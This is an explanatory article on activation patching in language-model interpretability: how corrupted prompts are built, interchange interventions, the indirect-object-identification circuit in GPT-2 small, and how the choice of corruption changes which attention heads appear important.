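# Corrupted prompts and interchange interventions in activation patching

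## Activation patching and why it needs a second prompt

Activation patching is a technique for finding which internal parts of a neural network produce a given behaviour. A researcher runs the network on one input and saves the numbers it computes along the way, then runs it on another input and overwrites some of the numbers with the saved ones. If the output changes, the overwritten part carried information that the output depends on. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into steps a person can follow. Most of the evidence about it comes from GPT-2, a family of language models OpenAI released in 2019, and from open models of up to about 8 billion parameters, which are much smaller than the leading commercial systems.

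### The parts of a language model

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. It first turns each token into an embedding, a vector of numbers. At every token position the model then keeps a running total, the residual stream, which starts from the embedding and which each layer reads from and adds to. Attention heads move information between positions: a head working at one token gives weights to that token and the earlier ones, or "attends" to them, and copies over part of what it finds there. MLP layers (short for multilayer perceptron) process each position separately. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the update at position i and layer l as

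h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + m(i, l)

where h is the residual stream, a is what the attention heads add and m is what the MLP layer adds. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable next token.

The component to patch can be a single head, an MLP layer, or the residual stream at one position. Its activation is the vector it outputs on a given input. GPT-2 small, which much of the work discussed below uses, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. Researchers label each head by layer and number, counting from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9.

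### The three runs

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) explains the procedure with two prompts about landmarks. The clean prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model should complete with "Paris". The corrupted prompt is "The Colosseum is in", for which the answer is "Rome".

1. Clean run: run the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt and save the activations.
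2. Corrupted run: run the model on the Colosseum prompt and record the output.
3. Patched run: run the model on the Colosseum prompt again, but replace the activation of one component with the value saved in the clean run. The later layers compute as usual from the altered value.

If the model now answers "Paris", that one activation was enough to carry the Eiffel Tower's identity, or something computed from it, to the output. Usually the patched output falls between the two originals, so researchers measure how far it moved. A common measure is the logit difference, here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", rescaled so that 0 matches the corrupted run and 1 matches the clean run. Repeating the patched run for each head or layer shows where the difference between the two prompts matters.

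The copying can go in either direction. Denoising, as in the three runs above, means patching clean activations into the run on the corrupted prompt to see what restores the behaviour. Noising means patching corrupted activations into the run on the clean prompt to see what breaks the behaviour. Despite its name, noising doesn't require random noise. The two directions can lead to quite different conclusions about the same component.

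### What the second prompt holds fixed

A simpler experiment would use only one prompt. Researchers would delete a component, for instance by setting its output to zero, and check whether the model still answers correctly. This is called ablation, and it is a standard tool, but its results are hard to interpret. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that the activations on "The Colosseum is in" hold many pieces of information, including that the sentence is in English, that it is about the Colosseum, and that it states a fact about a location. Deleting a component that matters for any one of these can spoil the answer, and the drop in performance looks the same in each case.

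The experimenter chooses which information to change by choosing the second prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda give three examples of prompts to pair with the Colosseum sentence. Patching from an Italian version locates where the model represents the language. Patching from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts that process the landmark and recall its location, because the language, grammar and topic stay the same. Patching between prompts that differ only in asking for "the city of" or "the country of" locates the parts that select which attribute to recall.

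Using an activation from a second prompt also causes less unintended disruption than setting the activation to zero. Zero is an arbitrary value, and later layers may depend on a component's average output as a roughly constant input. A value saved from another ordinary prompt is one the component produces in normal use. The patched model as a whole may still be in an abnormal state, because the new value is combined with activations from a different prompt.

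Patching can't find anything the two prompts share. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of two prompts, one asking which country Angela Merkel leads and the other asking the same about Joe Biden. Patching between them finds components that distinguish Merkel from Biden but misses any that represent "political leader" or "the answer is a country". Those components output roughly the same thing on both prompts, so swapping their activations changes almost nothing, even though deleting them might ruin the answer. A null result therefore shows only that swapping a component's activation between these two prompts doesn't affect the answer, not that the model doesn't need the component.

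### Where the method and its names come from

The method has several names because different groups arrived at it with different questions. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, took it from statistics, where causal mediation analysis separates the direct effect of a treatment from the effect that passes through an intermediate variable. In the standard example, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, a drug gives patients headaches, the patients take aspirin, and the aspirin also affects the disease. Vig and colleagues treated a neuron or an attention head as the intermediate variable. Given "The nurse said that", their GPT-2 model assigned 22.4% probability to "she" and 3.1% to "he". When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the probabilities were 2.4% and 31.5%. To measure the indirect effect through one neuron, they kept the nurse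 sentence and set the neuron to its value on the man sentence, which is a patch between two prompts. In GPT-2 small, the effects were concentrated in a few attention heads, and intervening on 10 heads had as much effect as intervening on all 144.

In the same year, *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020) defined the interchange intervention for a different purpose, which was to test whether BERT, an earlier language model from Google, followed a particular algorithm. An interchange intervention runs the model on one input, the base, while setting chosen activations to the values they take on another input, the source. The experimenter then checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a network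 that adds three numbers. If the network adds the first two at some location and the third afterwards, then patching that location from a run on (4, 5, 6) into a run on (1, 2, 3) should make it output 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. Neither input is "corrupted" here, and even a large change in the output doesn't count as success unless the new output is 12.

Meng and colleagues introduced the name causal tracing in 2022 for a procedure that uses only one text. They ran GPT-2 XL on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", then ran it again with random Gaussian noise added to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, restoring clean activations one at a time. Across 1,000 factual statements, they found strong effects in the middle layers at the subject's last token, mainly from MLP layers. Both this method and patching between two written prompts are still in use. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual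 Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) applies causal tracing to models that route each token through a few specialised sub-networks, and *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies it to models that generate text by filling in masked tokens. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) patches between two written prompts on a Gemma 4 model and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1.

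The name "resampling ablation" comes from Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 method for testing a hypothesis about a whole network. To test the claim that a component doesn't matter for a task, the experimenter replaces its activation with the one it has on another input drawn at random. Redwood Research argues that people who call a component unimportant mean that its output carries no information relevant to the task, and rarely that the model would run fine without it. A random swap tests whether the output carries such information while preserving the usual spread of values.

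*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) treats activation patching, causal tracing and interchange intervention as one computation, which is right for the copying step, but papers use the names inconsistently. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues note in *Causal Abstraction for Mechanistic Interpretability* that some papers count zeroed activations as patching and others don't. They propose "activation patch" for any intervention on a network's hidden vectors and "interchange intervention" for the specific case where the values come from another input. Heimersheim and Nanda advise against using "causal tracing" at all, because some people mean the noise procedure by it and others mean any patch from clean to corrupted. It is safer to check where a paper's replacement values came from and what the result was compared with than to rely on the name.

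### Indirect object identification

Many patching experiments use a task called indirect object identification (IOI). The model has to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". John, the subject, appears twice, while Mary, the indirect object, appears once. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small does this. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model preferred the indirect object to the subject 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

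A model can solve the task with a simple rule that finds the names, drops the one that repeats, and outputs the one that remains. Wang and colleagues identified 26 attention heads, in seven classes, that implement something close to this rule. A subset of a model's components that together carry out a behaviour is called a circuit.

| Class of heads | Where it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | The token after the first "John" | Copy information about the preceding token, "John", to this position |
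| Duplicate token heads | The second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and signal that the name is a repeat |
| Induction heads | The second "John" | Signal the same repeat by another route, by attending to the token after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10) | The last token | Read the signal at the second "John" and turn the name movers' attention away from the subject |
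| Name mover heads (9.6, 9.9, 10.0) | The last token | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover heads (10.7, 11.10) | The last token | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads (eight heads) | The last token | Take over the copying when the name movers are knocked out |

Wang and colleagues found these heads by starting at the logits and working backwards. They used path patching, a variant in which only selected later components receive the new activation and the rest of the model receives the old one. Their second prompt was the same sentence with three unrelated names, so that no name repeats, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". To test the result, they replaced everything outside the circuit's heads with averages over such three-name sentences, leaving the MLP layers alone. The circuit kept 87% of the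 full model's logit difference, but it is incomplete. By searching for heads to remove from both the circuit and the full model, they found sets whose removal left the two logit differences as much as 3.09 apart, nearly the entire original logit difference.

When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by a surprisingly small 5%, because other heads, called backup heads, made up for the loss. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) removed the signal gradually, and seven of the ten later heads they could test in this circuit responded in proportion to the amount removed. This fits heads that always push against the name movers, and push less as the signal weakens, better than it fits heads that switch on only after a failure. In either case, patching a name mover also changes what other heads do, which makes the name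 mover look less important than it is.

The circuit is also specific to one model. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of heads whose activations, when swapped in from another prompt, reliably make the model give that prompt's answer. At the same threshold, the set had three heads in GPT-2 small and two in each of five models with the same architecture, which differed from one another only in their random training seed. All six models solve the task at least 98.9% of the time. These numbers are far below 26 because the test looks only for heads that carry the answer, and a few heads near the output can carry an answer that many earlier heads helped to compute.

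In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda runs an ordinary patching sweep in which the clean prompt is nearly the same sentence, with a bag in place of the drink. The corrupted prompt replaces the second "John" with "Mary", which changes the answer from "Mary" to "John". He patches the clean residual stream into the corrupted run, one layer and one position at a time. In the early layers, patching restores the answer "Mary" only at the position of the replaced name. Around layers 7 and 8, the effect moves to the last token and stays there. This agrees with the circuit, whose S-inhibition heads are in those layers.

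But the sweep's result would also fit other circuits. Nanda notes that the heads in layers 7 and 8 might only carry the name "John" to the last token, with the model checking for a repeated name afterwards, and the sweep would look the same. The sweep locates the information about who the second subject is, but it doesn't show what the model does with that information. It also doesn't show how the model knows that a name should come next, or whether the order of "John" and "Mary" in the opening clause matters, because both features are the same in the two prompts.

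## How to build a corrupted prompt by swapping tokens

Symmetric token replacement, as Zhang and Nanda call it, produces both the Colosseum prompt and Nanda's corrupted IOI prompt. The experimenter swaps the tokens that matter for the answer with similar ones and keeps the prompt the same length. The result is an ordinary prompt for the same task, so either the original or the new prompt can serve as the clean one. Zhang and Nanda say a corrupted prompt should be statistically like a fresh draw of a clean prompt, so that someone who saw only the corrupted prompts couldn't tell they had been changed.

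### The procedure

1. Name the variable. Decide which one fact about the input should differ, such as which landmark the sentence is about or which name repeats.
2. Find the tokens that carry it. If a landmark's name appears twice, both mentions have to change.
3. Choose replacements of the same type (a first name for a first name, a two-digit number for a two-digit number) that take up the same number of tokens.
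4. Check the pair. Split both prompts into tokens and compare them position by position, read the new prompt as text, and run the model on both.
5. Repair or discard the pairs that fail.

### An IOI pair, and one that fails

In the clean prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the variable is which name repeats, and the second "John" determines it. The natural replacement is "Mary", because it is a first name, a single token, and already in the sentence. The corrupted prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to".

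Both prompts have 14 tokens and differ only at position 9, counting from zero. The correct answer changes from "Mary" to "John". Replacing the name with a pronoun would also make a grammatical sentence ("she gave a drink to"), but the prompts would then also differ in whether the subject is a name, and that difference would affect the patching results.

The remaining check is to run the model on both prompts and confirm that the swap changes its prediction. Across 500 prompts of this kind, Zhang and Nanda found that GPT-2 small gave the original indirect object an average probability of 0.48 on the clean prompts and 0.03 on the corrupted ones.

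Now suppose that the indirect object is Siobhan instead of Mary, and that the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) splits this name into "Si", "ob" and "han". The same swap gives a corrupted prompt that is two tokens longer, and everything after the second name moves out of line:

| Position | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | , | John | gave | a | drink | to | | |
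| Corrupted | , | Si | ob | han | gave | a | drink | to |

A script that copies position 15 from the clean run would put the activation of the final "to" onto "a". The output might well change, but the experimenter would learn little about IOI from the change. The model's logits score one next token, so the experimenter would also be measuring the answer by the score of "Si", which can begin other names. Going back to a name that the tokenizer keeps whole fixes both problems.

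Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) ran this check when building their dataset for *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods. They put every first name into the sentence "I am {name}" and verified that it was a single token in each of their models. Testing the name inside a sentence matters because tokenizers such as GPT-2's treat a word with a space before it as different from the same word at the start of a text. They generated 40,000 IOI instances from 43 sentence templates, 166 first names, 319 objects and 247 places.

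### A pair of facts

Zhang and Nanda built PairedFacts, a set of 145 pairs of factual recall prompts, from prompts that Meng and colleagues had collected. The prompts in each pair have the same number of tokens under GPT-2's tokenizer but different answers. One pair is "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" (Paris) and "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of" (Kyoto).

The two prompts differ only in the landmark, whose name spans several tokens. The two names must take up the same number of tokens to keep the rest of the sentence aligned, even though one has three words and the other two. "Tower" and "Temple" therefore sit at the same position. "The Kinkakuji Temple" would read a little better, but the extra token would shift everything after it. The match is looser within the names, since "The" in the first prompt lines up with the first piece of "Kinkakuji". An experimenter can therefore compare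 the name's last token across the two prompts with more confidence than its first, and Zhang and Nanda compare the last.

They used each pair in both directions, so that each prompt was the clean one once. GPT-2 XL gave the correct token an average probability of 49% on these prompts. The correct token's logit was on average 6.85 higher than the paired answer's, and a gap of that size makes the correct token roughly 900 times as probable as the paired answer.

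Two prompts can have the same length and different answers but still differ in more than one way. Another pair in the dataset is "Schreckhorn belongs to the continent of" (Europe) and "Afghanistan belongs to the continent of" (Asia). Schreckhorn is a mountain and Afghanistan is a country, so patching between the two may find components that distinguish mountains from countries as well as those that distinguish Europe from Asia. Researchers have to read the pairs to catch this kind of problem.

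### Answers that fit in one token

The logit difference compares two logits at one position, so each answer should be a single token, or at least the two answers should begin with different tokens. Numbers cause the most trouble because some models split them into several tokens. Mueller and colleagues created about 75,000 addition and subtraction prompts with numbers of up to two digits. Llama 3.1 and GPT-2 have a single token for each numerical answer, while Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 give every digit its own token. In Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5, the answers to 27 + 64 = 91 and 26 + 64 = 90 both begin with the token "9", so the logit difference at that position is always zero.

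Mueller and colleagues left Gemma and Qwen out of the arithmetic tests in the part of the benchmark that compares circuits. They kept Gemma's arithmetic in a second part, which tests hypotheses about intermediate variables and is scored by whether the whole output matches the prediction. The problem with digits therefore comes from the score as much as from the model, and a different score can avoid it.

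The alternative is to restrict the inputs. In their arithmetic tests on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, Zhang and Nanda drew numbers from 1 to 250 for addition and subtraction and from 1 to 23 for multiplication, because the tokenizer splits large integers. In another task, GPT-2 small completes sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a later year. For this task they used only years that the tokenizer splits into two pairs of digits, such as "17" and "45", so that a swap could change the last two digits without changing the century.

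The paper's swap for the year task always replaces the last two digits with "01". Almost any ending is later than 01, so this removes the constraint on the model's answer. The swap doesn't quite meet the paper's own standard, since a fresh draw of clean prompts would contain many different years, not only ones like 1701 and 1801. Each prompt still looks ordinary on its own, which probably matters most for the activations.

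### Plausible text and a model that can do the task

A grammatical prompt can still be odd enough to change how the model processes it. Mueller and colleagues measured this more or less by accident, using simple multiple-choice questions. One original question is "Salmon meat is pink. What color is salmon meat?", followed by four lettered colours. Swapping only the noun gives "A banana is pink. What color is a banana?". The answer is still in the prompt, but the statement conflicts with what the model has learned about bananas.

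Llama 3.1 8B answered 92% of the original questions correctly. Accuracy fell to 70% when only the noun changed and to 72% when only the colour changed. When both changed, so that the prompt said "A banana is yellow", accuracy was 96%. These figures are rough because the public test set has only 50 questions. Qwen 2.5 0.5B showed no drop, scoring 100% on all four versions. The most likely explanation for Llama's drop is that the colour stated in the implausible prompts conflicts with the one the model learned in training. A patch between a plausible and an implausible prompt would then also identify components that handle this conflict, which the experimenter did not intend to study.

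The model also has to perform the task on both prompts. If it fails on the clean prompt, there is no behaviour to trace. GPT-2 small, for example, got none of Mueller and colleagues' addition problems right, so it would be a poor subject for a study of addition. Failure on the corrupted prompt is easier to overlook. The activations saved from that run then don't come from a working computation of the other answer, so there is no way to predict what inserting them should do. Qwen 2.5 0.5B, for example, answered all the original colour questions correctly, but only 52% when random letters replaced the labels A, B, C and D.

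Researchers usually filter out examples the model gets wrong. When testing intermediate variables, Mueller and colleagues dropped every example where the model erred on the original prompt or any of its counterfactual prompts. Zhang and Nanda discarded the arithmetic prompts where GPT-J's top-ranked token was wrong. After this filtering, the conclusions apply only to cases where the model succeeds and can't explain its mistakes.

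The filter's strictness depends on what counts as a correct answer. Mueller and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B's most probable next token was the right name on 71% of the IOI prompts in MIB, but that the model gave the right name a higher probability than the other name on 100% of them. A study that uses the logit difference between the names therefore has little reason to discard the 29% of prompts where the model ranked some other word first.

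### Whether the answer has to change

Many designs need a swap that changes the answer, so that there is a difference for the patch to restore or destroy. Other designs keep the answer and change something else. Mueller and colleagues made eight corrupted versions of every IOI prompt, and these include both kinds. In the example below, the dots stand for words about a visit to a car dealership, which are the same in every version:

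| What changes | Prompt | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | After Nick and John […], Nick offered a nail to | John |
| Order of the first two names | After John and Nick […], Nick offered a nail to | John |
| Second subject becomes the indirect object | After Nick and John […], John offered a nail to | Nick |
| Random new names, same pattern | After Max and Fred […], Max offered a nail to | Fred |
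| Second subject becomes a third name | After Nick and John […], Bob offered a nail to | None |

The other four versions combine the order, subject and random-name changes. Each swap makes different components look important, even though all of these prompts pass the checks on length and grammar. The version with Bob resembles the three-name corruption of Wang and colleagues, and both are called "ABC". However, Mueller and colleagues keep the first two names, while Wang and colleagues replace all three.

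In-context learning, where a prompt teaches a task through examples, needs a different sort of swap because the information lies in the relation between words. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, used clean prompts such as "Hot→Cold, Big→Small, Clean→?", which the model should complete with "Dirty". The corrupted version, "House→Cold, Eagle→Small, Clean→?", changes only the left-hand words of the examples, so the pairs are no longer opposites and don't point to "Dirty" as the answer. The researchers then patched activations from clean runs into the corrupted run and measured how much the probability of "Dirty" rose.

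The dataset covers seven relations in three formats (open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language, and multiple choice), with 50 prompts for each of the 21 combinations. The models are versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 with up to 72 billion parameters, well above the usual size in this literature. This kind of corruption isn't symmetric, because "House→Cold" doesn't demonstrate any other task. Patching from the corrupted prompt into the clean one would insert activations that carry no rule, so no rival answer would appear.

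Open-ended facts have too many acceptable continuations. After "Rome is the capital of", a model can reasonably go on with "Italy", "the" or "a", and a patch that moves it from one to another may mean nothing. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) takes pairs of prompts with the same relation but different subjects and answers from CounterFact, a dataset by Meng and colleagues. It adds an instruction to choose from a list, which for the Rome prompt is France, Spain, UK, Italy, Egypt or "unknown". The prompt about Paris has the same list, so the two prompts differ only in the city.

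The list makes the outputs easy to compare, but it also puts the correct answer in the prompt, so the model can select a country it has just read. This may matter, since in the training data for Llama 3.1 8B, patching layers 8 to 15 at the listed correct answer changed the output in 1,266 cases and left it the same in 52. These counts are only suggestive, because Li and colleagues selected cases to make changed and unchanged outputs about equally common. They were training a model to predict the result of each patch, and most patches change nothing, so without the selection that model could have scored well by always guessing "unchanged". Because of the selection, the dataset doesn't measure how often patching changes an answer.

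### When the prompts have different lengths

The simplest way to handle a pair with unequal lengths is to exclude it. This favours short and common words, and for some tasks it leaves almost no pairs. Mueller and colleagues also used school science questions from the ARC dataset, where the wording varies so much between questions that there is no template for matching tokens to swap. For this dataset, they dropped swaps that change meaning and changed only the positions and labels of the answer options.

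Another response is to patch only the positions that still line up. If an equal-length swap comes early and the length mismatch comes later, every position before the mismatch is usable. Patching positions before the first changed token does nothing, however, because heads never attend to later tokens, so the activations there are the same in both runs.

Experimenters can instead match positions from the end, so that the last token is paired with the last token. But GPT-2 adds a vector for the position number to each token's embedding, so the copied activation may carry traces of the wrong number. Opiełka and colleagues average each head's output at the last token over many clean prompts before patching. The lengths of the prompts then don't matter much, but the experiment can't show what happens at earlier positions.

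When an experimenter studies the effect of adding text to a prompt, the two prompts have to differ in length. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, the clean prompt describes a moral dilemma, and the second prompt adds a suggestion that the person who wrote it is in the wrong. The researchers run the model over the same written response after each prompt. The response tokens are then identical in both runs, so the researchers can compare the model's next-token predictions at each position in the response. However, the model wrote that response after only one of the two prompts. The comparison therefore shows how the suggestion shifts the model's prediction of each next word in a given text, but not how two freely written answers would diverge.

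To trace the effect back into the model, the researchers trained a small network to edit the residual stream at the middle layer so that the model's predictions resemble those under the other prompt. This method doesn't require matching tokens between the prompts. But on the distilled DeepSeek model, the edits closed only 47.8% of the gap between the two sets of predictions, so the analysis missed about half of the suggestion's effect. The researchers used the trained edits to find promising positions, then tested those positions with ordinary patching.

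In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) uses existing pairs of answers instead of constructing corrupted prompts. He studies reward models, which score a chatbot's answers and whose scores developers use to train the chatbot. Datasets for these models contain pairs of answers to the same question, one that people preferred and one that they rejected, and Nadaf treats the two as the clean and corrupted prompts. This gave him about 695 pairs for each of two models. But because nobody chose which variable to change, the two answers can differ in accuracy, tone and length all at once. When a patch moves the score, researchers can't tell from the pair which of these differences was responsible.

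If no suitable replacement exists, Zhang and Nanda accept adding noise to the embeddings as a fallback. This keeps the prompt the same length but has its own problems.

### When the model recovers from the corruption

A prompt pair can pass every check on its text and still be useless because the model gives the original answer to the corrupted prompt. Garg and Beck (2026) studied this case in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*. They damaged prompts for five language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters by deleting words, replacing words, scrambling the letters inside words, or inserting irrelevant sentences. They left the answer options and the supporting labels intact, so the correct answer stayed the same. Deletion and replacement reduced accuracy most, and irrelevant sentences reduced it least.

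Recovery doesn't seem to require training on damaged text. Garg and Beck also trained a small 10-layer model, with attention heads but no MLP layers, on clean number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8. When they corrupted 40% of a sequence, the remaining numbers were enough for the model to work out the rule and predict the next number correctly about half the time.

They then patched clean activations into the corrupted runs. In the first layer of the small model, patching a corrupted position changed the correct answer's logit about 20 times as much as patching an intact one. By layers 3 and 4, the intact positions had the larger effect, and in the late layers nearly all the effect was at the final position. The shift was similar in the language models, where Garg and Beck could patch only the prompts with replaced or misspelled words, because patching requires the tokens in the clean and corrupted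 prompts to line up.

For an experimenter who wants the answer to change, a recovered prompt mainly distorts the score. The rescaled logit difference (LD) is

effect = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

If the clean logit difference is 3.5 and the corrupted one is −3.5, a patch that adds 0.1 has a normalized effect of about 0.01. If the model still favors the original answer after the swap, with a corrupted logit difference of 3.3, the same patch has a normalized effect of 0.5. A few such pairs can produce a large average effect when a researcher normalizes each pair before averaging. Checking that the answer changes in every pair, and not only on average, prevents this. Changing every token that carries the variable also prevents it, since a second mention of the Eiffel Tower later in the prompt may be enough for the model to recover the original answer.

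When a model takes several kinds of input, information removed from the text may still be present in another input. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) corrupted the written instructions of two robot-control models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, and left the camera images unchanged. They replaced words with synonyms or more general terms, reversed directions ("left" for "right"), named objects that weren't in the scene, or removed the instruction entirely. They excluded any sample to which a swap didn't apply, such as an instruction that didn't mention a direction. Even an empty instruction could serve as the corrupted input because they patched inside the module that generates the robot's movements, not at the words of the instruction.

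Reversing directions had an especially strong effect on both models, while naming an absent object, which makes the task impossible, had comparatively little effect. The models may have relied on the images, which still showed the original objects, but that can't be the whole explanation because removing the instruction also had a strong effect with the same images. Wulff and Cangelosi compared every output with the movements in the original demonstration, so their results show where the wording influences the movement, but not whether the models interpreted the altered instruction correctly.

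## Why different swaps point to different components

Patching replaces one activation with another, so all it adds to a run is the difference between the two. For a single component, the patch adds

d = a(source) − a(base)

where the base run receives the patch and the source run supplies the new value. If d is zero, the patched run is identical to the unpatched one, however much the model relies on the component. If d is small, the score changes by roughly g · d, where g is the gradient, a vector that gives how fast the score rises as each number in the activation rises. A component therefore shows up only if its activation differs between the prompts and the later layers turn that difference into a change in the score. This is why patching can't find anything the two prompts share.

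The corrupted prompt affects both factors. It determines d directly, and when researchers patch clean activations into the corrupted run, it also determines what the later layers do with d, because those layers combine the patched activation with the rest of the corrupted prompt.

### What a swap leaves out

Heimersheim and Nanda give an invented example in which a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the logit of "Prize" when both words are present there. Suppose researchers replace "Nobel" with a random word and patch corrupted activations into the clean run. In the corrupted run the head copies the random word, so patching either the head or the neuron breaks the completion. If they replace "Peace" instead, the head still copies "Nobel", so its output is the same in both runs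 and patching it has no effect. Someone who ran only the second experiment would leave the head out of the circuit, even though the model needs it to produce "Prize".

The same thing happens with the Colosseum prompts. "The Colosseum is in the city of" and "The Colosseum is in the country of" have identical activations at "Colosseum", since they differ only at a later token. Patching therefore can't detect what the model recalls about the landmark at that position, even though both answers depend on it. Changing the landmark to the Louvre does change those activations, but both prompts then ask for the same attribute, so patching misses the components that register which attribute is requested. With the Italian translation, patching would miss the recall itself if the model recalls the location the same way in both languages.

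Swapping between the Merkel and Biden prompts can't reveal a component that only signals that the answer is a country, and neither could swapping between prompts about any other two national leaders. To reveal it, researchers need two prompts whose answers differ in type, such as one about Merkel and one about the head of a company. That pair would also reveal all the components that distinguish the two people.

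### Corrupting one IOI sentence in several ways

Heimersheim and Nanda list several corruptions of the sentence "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". The table below shows only the three names, in the order they appear. The swap that changes only the order of the first two names comes from the dataset of Mueller and colleagues.

| Change | Names | Correct answer | What patching traces |
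|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean prompt) | John, Mary, John | Mary, the second name | |
| New names, same pattern | Alice, Bob, Alice | Bob, the second name | Where the model represents the names |
| Swap the roles | John, Mary, Mary | John, the first name | The indirect object's name and its position |
| Swap the two names everywhere | Mary, John, Mary | John, the second name | The indirect object's name, but not its position |
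| Swap only the order of the first two | Mary, John, John | Mary, the first name | The indirect object's position, but not its name |
| Break the repetition | John, Mary, Alice | None | Whatever depends on a name being repeated |
| Change every name | Alice, Bob, Charlie | None | All the components that handle the names |

These swaps are easy to mix up. Heimersheim and Nanda describe swapping the names everywhere as a change of position that keeps each name's role. But in their example, John and Mary exchange roles, and the indirect object is still the second name.

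Swapping the roles, the most common corruption for IOI, changes both the name and the position of the answer, so a head that responds to it could be carrying either. The next two swaps in the table can distinguish these cases. If a head carries only the position of the repeated name, patching it has no effect when the two names are swapped everywhere, because that position stays the same. Swapping only the order changes the position, so copying the head's activation from the order-swapped prompt into the clean run should make later heads copy the first name instead of the second. The model should then answer "John", which is wrong for both prompts. A head that carries the name itself would show the opposite pattern.

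### Which tokens to corrupt

Zhang and Nanda measured how much the choice of tokens matters in GPT-2 small. They patched each head's clean output into the corrupted run, averaged the effects over 500 IOI sentences, and counted a head as found if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean of all heads. In one experiment they changed the second subject name to the indirect object. In the other they replaced the first subject name and the indirect object with random names and kept the second subject name. With swapped tokens and the logit difference as the score, they found these heads:

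| Tokens changed | Names in the corrupted prompt | Heads found |
|---|---|---|
| Second subject | John, Mary, Mary | Induction head 5.5; S-inhibition heads 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10; name mover 9.9; negative name movers 10.7 and 11.10 |
| First subject and indirect object | Alice, Bob, John | Name movers 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0; negative name movers 10.7 and 11.10 |

The first experiment, which corrupted the second subject, missed heads 9.6 and 10.0, two of the three name movers that write the answer. The second, which corrupted the other two names, found all three name movers but none of the S-inhibition heads that steer them. Zhang and Nanda repeated both experiments with two other scores and with noise in place of swapped tokens, for six combinations of score and corruption method. Corrupting the second subject missed 9.6 and 10.0 every time. Corrupting the other two names revealed all three name movers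 in five combinations and only 9.9 in the sixth.

According to Zhang and Nanda, the two corruptions trace different information. Changing the second subject changes which of the two names is the answer, so patching traces that choice. Replacing the first two names while keeping their positions lets patching locate where the model handles the names themselves.

This explains why the second experiment finds the name movers, but not why it misses the S-inhibition heads. Their activations probably differ between the two prompts, since "John" repeats in the clean prompt and no name repeats in the corrupted one. However, restoring an S-inhibition head only steers the name movers towards the second name, which is "Bob" in the corrupted prompt. This raises neither the "Mary" logit nor the "John" logit, so the difference between them hardly changes. By contrast, a name mover's clean output already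 contains "Mary", so restoring it raises the "Mary" logit regardless of which names are in the corrupted prompt.

In the first experiment, both names are still in the sentence, so the patch only has to steer the model to the right one. Restoring the S-inhibition heads together recovered the whole logit difference (1.04, where 1 matches the clean run). A single S-inhibition head can redirect several name movers at once, while a patched name mover restores only its own contribution. The rule for counting heads probably adds to the contrast, because strong effects from the S-inhibition heads widen the spread and so raise the threshold that heads 9.6 and 10.0 have to exceed.

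Together the two experiments found nine of the 26 heads in the circuit. The first experiment was unlikely to detect the previous token heads, because they act just after the first "John", where the two prompts are still identical. Zhang and Nanda conclude that recovering the full circuit also takes path patching and a lot of manual inspection. They recommend corrupting different tokens whenever a task allows it.

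### Swapping the letter or the content of an answer

To answer a multiple-choice question, a model has to pick the right option and then output its letter. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) tried to separate these two steps in Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B. Their simplest prompts say "This object is white. What color is this object?" and list four colours. Suppose the clean list begins "(A) white, (B) grey". One kind of corrupted prompt swaps the letters, so the list begins "(B) white, (A) grey". The other swaps the colours, so the list begins "(A) grey, (B) white". Both swaps change the correct answer from A to B.

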